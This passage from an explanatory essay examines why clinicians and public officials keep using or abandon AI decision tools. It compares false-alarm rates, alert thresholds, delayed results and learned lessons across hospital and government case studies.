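| The AI correctly identifies most bleeds | 32.3% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 10.8% |
| The extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| I would recommend continuing to use it | 29.2% |

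The software identified most bleeds, but only a third of radiologists agreed that it did. Some of the others may have been unsure, because the survey counted neutral answers as not agreeing. But a radiologist who often sees false alarms could easily come to think the software is inaccurate in general.

The radiologists had some reason to be reluctant to trust a flag that conflicted with their own reading. About four in five flags were false, so a radiologist who sees no bleed on a flagged scan is usually right. But the accuracy study can't show how often the software was right in these conflicts. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) explain in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* that the study used the radiologists' own reports as the correct answer. A bleed that only the software noticed would have counted as a false alarm.

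It is also uncertain whether the false alarms outweighed the software's benefits. Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a scan with a false flag, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for one on which they and the software both found no bleed. The difference adds up to about 77 hours over 14 months. Radiologists might have needed some of that time anyway, because image artefacts and the effects of earlier surgery can cause false flags and may also make a scan harder to read.

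The benefit depends on how many bleeds the radiologists would have missed without the software, which neither study measured. If they would have missed 1% of the 1,192 bleeds it flagged, the software prevented 12 missed bleeds and took a little over six hours for each, which many hospitals would accept. If they would have found them all, the 77 hours prevented no missed bleeds.

One US hospital stopped using a similar tool, which looked for blocked arteries in patients with suspected stroke. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool found both blockages among 48 patients and correctly cleared 92% of the rest. But only a third of its alarms were correct, whereas the manufacturer had reported 95% to 98%. The manufacturer's figures came from groups in which about half of the patients had a blockage, compared with 4.1%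 at the hospital.

Scaringi and colleagues attribute the tool's removal to a cognitive bias they call the "accuracy paradox". This is only partly fair to the radiologists, who were right that most of the tool's alarms were false, though they would have been wrong to conclude that it performed worse than advertised. The hospital could have prevented the surprise by calculating the expected share of false alarms for its own patients. With only two blockages, the hospital also had almost no evidence about how many the tool would miss.

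### Alert thresholds

Most detection software scores each case and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how many cases the software catches and how many false alarms it raises, so it affects measured accuracy. It also determines how often the software interrupts people, which makes it part of deployment. The table shows approximate figures per 1,000 scans for the bleed detector, alongside figures for an invented stricter threshold.

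| Per 1,000 scans, 27 with a bleed | Existing threshold | Stricter threshold (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 20 | 16 |
| Bleeds not flagged | 7 | 11 |
| False alarms | 77 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 21% | 44% |
| Overall accuracy | 91.7% | 96.9% |

Both columns show the same model, which ranks the scans in the same order. With the stricter threshold, radiologists would see about a quarter as many false alarms and might be more willing to keep the software. But the software would leave four more bleeds unflagged, which matters if the radiologists would miss them too. A hospital that chose the threshold by overall accuracy alone would be ignoring those extra unflagged bleeds.

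*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared three AI tools for detecting intracranial bleeds in routine use. The most sensitive tool also raised the most false alarms.

Where an organisation uses the software can matter as much as the threshold. If the Veterans' detector had the same error rates in a group in which 12% of patients had a bleed, about 57% of its flags would be correct instead of 21%. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports nearly the same result for a detector in a trauma department, where about 12% of scans had a bleed and 56.7% of flags were correct. A hospital could therefore make the alarms more credible by running the software only on scans from patients with head injuries, but it would lose any help with the other scans.

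### Results that arrive too late

Accurate advice is of little use if it arrives after the decision has been made. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, studied software that marks fractures on X-rays in two Danish emergency departments. Of the 56 staff who answered their survey, 51 were satisfied with the software's ease of use and 46 preferred having it to working without it. Although 38 assessed X-rays every day, only 17 used the software daily.

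Twenty-one staff said they sometimes skipped the software because results came late, 14 because they distrusted the output and five because they were confident in their own diagnosis. The measured delay between X-ray and result ranged from 6 to 23 minutes and averaged 8 minutes. If a clinician already had the image open, the result did not appear until they closed the image and reopened it, so experienced staff who looked at X-rays immediately were especially likely to miss it.

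A better model would not have helped staff who had already treated the patient when its result arrived. The delay came from how the AI was deployed, and Jul and colleagues traced the need to reopen images to the hospital's image-viewing system rather than the AI. They could not tell how much this reduced use, because the system did not log when staff consulted the software.

Despite users' high satisfaction, there was no measurable benefit to patients. Specialists at the hospital review the emergency department's X-rays on the next working day. They changed the treatment plan for 7.7% of patients before the software was introduced, 8.4% when it was available part of the time and 8.5% when it was always available. These differences could easily be due to chance. Changes of plan are also only a rough measure of missed fractures, because plans can change for other reasons.

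*Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of clinics in Thailand that used AI to screen for eye disease in people with diabetes. Poor lighting and slow internet connections impaired the system's performance and caused delays, problems that a laboratory test with good photographs would not have revealed. Some nurses went back to their old routine.

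### Lessons learned and benefits that staff can't see

People may also stop using a tool because they have already learned what they needed from it. Researchers gave German family doctors a decision aid called arriba-PPI to help them prescribe fewer unnecessary proton pump inhibitors, which lower stomach acid. The doctor entered the patient's details during a consultation, and the program displayed a traffic light showing whether it was reasonable to stop the drug. In a randomised trial, doctors with the program prescribed 22.3% less of these drugs after six months than doctors without it.

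Kornder, Bücker and colleagues (2026), in *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing*, interviewed 26 of the 80 doctors who had received the program. Most had stopped using it once the trial was over. Several said they had absorbed its main message, and one said he had "more or less kept the indication in mind". Others mentioned having too little time or too few suitable patients, or said that nobody had reinstalled the program after a licence renewal.

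It is sensible for a doctor who has learned when to stop these drugs to give up the program, because opening it takes time and its answer is no longer new. A usage count would make this success look like a failure. But the interviews don't show whether the doctors kept prescribing less, and a new colleague would not have learned when to stop the drugs. Some participants also said they had used the program only because the study required it, so they had no regular habit to lose.

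Staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave a similar explanation for the declining use of a different tool. In 2017, the hospital introduced a score from 0 to 100 that predicts which patients will be readmitted. It appears in the patient's record in red, yellow or green. The hospital wanted to reduce readmissions partly because the government's Medicare programme financially penalises hospitals with too many of them.

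For *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2026), Sperber, Haas and colleagues held three workshops with five to ten staff in each, including case managers, therapists and junior doctors. Case managers said the red alerts had prompted them to ask certain patients more questions. Over time, they learned which patients these were and asked the questions without looking at the score.

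Other staff had little evidence that the score worked. Readmissions are uncommon, and the staff who discharge a patient often don't handle the return. Suppose a case manager sees ten high-risk patients a month, three of whom would normally come back, and the score helps prevent one in ten of those returns. The case manager would see about one fewer readmission every three months and couldn't tell that from luck. Scott Rockart, a member of the team, told Duke University's Fuqua School of Business for *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, "It may not be obvious that it actually works."

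The hospital's attention also faded. Training declined as staff changed jobs and the COVID-19 pandemic took priority. Staff could see how long patients stayed much more easily than whether they were readmitted, and efforts to shorten stays sometimes conflicted with efforts to prevent readmissions. Junior doctors also said that looking at the score seemed futile when someone else made the decision.

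Sperber and colleagues turned these explanations into a simulation, which assumed that every red alert was correct and that acting on one always prevented a readmission. Interest still declined as the hospital approached its target, because the financial pressure eased. When the researchers added strong competing priorities, the hospital trained fewer people and prevented fewer readmissions. Interest lasted much longer when they lowered the number of prevented readmissions that staff needed to see from 100 a month to 3.5.

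The simulation shows that use can fall even if a tool is perfectly accurate. It does not show that this happened at Duke, because the researchers chose the numbers to explore their explanation and did not estimate them from the hospital's data. The workshops also did not establish whether the real score prevented any readmissions, and doctors save time by ignoring a score that does not change a patient's care.

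### Why the same errors divide users

People can also react very differently to the same mistakes. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how Portuguese officials used a language model to check claims for energy-saving home improvements. There were about 80,000 applications, averaging 11 documents each. The model compared each claim with the documents and marked every item as needing either no verification or a manual check. Reviewers made the final decision.

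Productivity rose by about 20% after the system arrived, but reviewers' opinions of it differed. Those who had helped to develop it were enthusiastic. Among those who joined later, people with long experience evaluating applications often found it very useful, and some estimated time savings of up to 40%. Others had trouble using it or lost confidence after seeing errors, though most were minor mistakes or false alerts.

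In a test of 200 applications, 88% of the system's outputs were accurate. The test covered about 7,000 items, or 35 per application, so an average application contained about four errors, and a reviewer would see mistakes almost every time. Someone who had helped to build the system might recognise a misspelling as harmless, but a newcomer might conclude from it that nothing on the page was reliable.

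Marques and colleagues tried to keep false alerts low because each one creates manual work. Missed discrepancies are less annoying but potentially more serious, because a trusting reviewer could approve a wrong payment if the system marks it as needing no verification. Such errors were rare in the test, but reviewers who became more cautious after seeing mistakes may have been more likely to catch them.

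Marques and colleagues recommend explaining the system's limits to sceptical reviewers so that they tolerate small errors. Helping to develop a system may also make people more willing to use it, as permission to adjust a forecast did in the student experiments. But people who were already enthusiastic may have volunteered for the development work. The study does not report how many reviewers belonged to each group or how many stopped using the system, so the groups may be less equal in size than the description suggests.

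### Accuracy and deployment as reasons to continue

Judging by the reasons users give, deployment may matter more than accuracy. In the review by Newton and colleagues, poor fit with existing work was a barrier in 28 sets of results, while poor data or recommendations were a barrier in 10. In the Danish survey, more people skipped the fracture software because of delays than because of distrust. Kenyan clinicians said they skipped on-demand advice when they felt confident. Users of coding agents complained about constant approval requests.

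These counts depend on how researchers classify the reasons. Newton and colleagues put alert fatigue under fit with existing work and system performance under usefulness. But false alarms can cause alert fatigue, so if a doctor stops reading warnings because most are wrong, researchers could count this as a workflow problem when the underlying problem is accuracy. The counts also measure how many studies mentioned a reason, not how many people stopped because of it.

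For the bleed detector, by contrast, good integration was evidently not enough to make most users want to keep it. Almost half of all respondents said the software fitted smoothly into their work, but fewer than a third wanted to continue with it. In written comments, 22 radiologists complained about false alarms and seven about late or missing results.

Interviews that extended beyond medicine revealed reasons that fit neither category. Yu, Chen, Talwalkar and Heidari interviewed 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector or had studied such work closely. The researchers identified four influences on voluntary use: the person's background, their view of the AI, the consequences for themselves and the effects on others. One participant pointed out that a defence lawyer cannot cross-examine a score the way they can cross-examine an expert about a defendant's risk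 of reoffending. Making the score more accurate or improving the screen would not remove that objection.

Accuracy may also seem less important than it is because organisations rarely introduce software they know to be poor. If all the tools in a survey are reasonably accurate, differences in accuracy can't explain much of the variation in use. Deployment varies more, so people have more to say about it. The same people might immediately abandon a much less accurate tool, however well it fitted into their work.

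None of these studies shows whether a model's accuracy or the way it is deployed matters more, because none varied both. The two Veterans studies come closest, since one measured the detector's accuracy and the other asked radiologists whether they wanted to keep it. But the radiologists all had the same software, and neither study tested a different threshold or way of delivering the results. To compare the effects, a hospital network could randomly assign its sites to an older or newer model, with results that appear either immediately or after several minutes. It could then count how often radiologists still opened the results a year later.

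Until then, the cases support only the more modest claim that a serious fault in either accuracy or deployment can be enough to discourage people from using a tool. The stroke tool detected every blockage but raised too many false alarms for the radiologists who used it. Most staff trusted the fracture software, but staff did not use it when its results came late.

### Who the surveys miss

People may not know or admit why they changed their behaviour. Only four of the 65 radiologists said they looked less carefully at scans that the bleed detector had cleared. The true number may be higher, because few professionals would readily admit to checking less, and those who check less may not notice. The German doctors had to remember consultations from months earlier, and some of their interviews lasted only five minutes.

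Small samples make it risky to compare groups. Among the radiologists, 12 of 23 brain imaging specialists said false alarms outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of 42 others. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), but it would not have been if two or three specialists had answered differently. Specialists may gain less from the software because they miss fewer bleeds, though the survey did not test this.

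People who have stopped using a tool are also less likely to answer questions about it. Up to 86 people could have taken part in the Danish survey, and 56 did. The 46 who preferred having the software were 82% of those who answered, but could be as few as 53% of all staff if nobody else shared their view. Schaffernak and colleagues interviewed 22 eye-care staff about what would make them adopt and keep using AI, but 12 did not use any in their daily work and could only describe what they expected.

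An organisation could fill part of this gap by using its logs to find people whose use has dropped and asking them why within a week or two. The right response would depend on the reason. A doctor who has learned what the tool advises needs nothing more, a radiologist tired of false alarms may need a different threshold, and a nurse whose results arrive late needs a faster connection.
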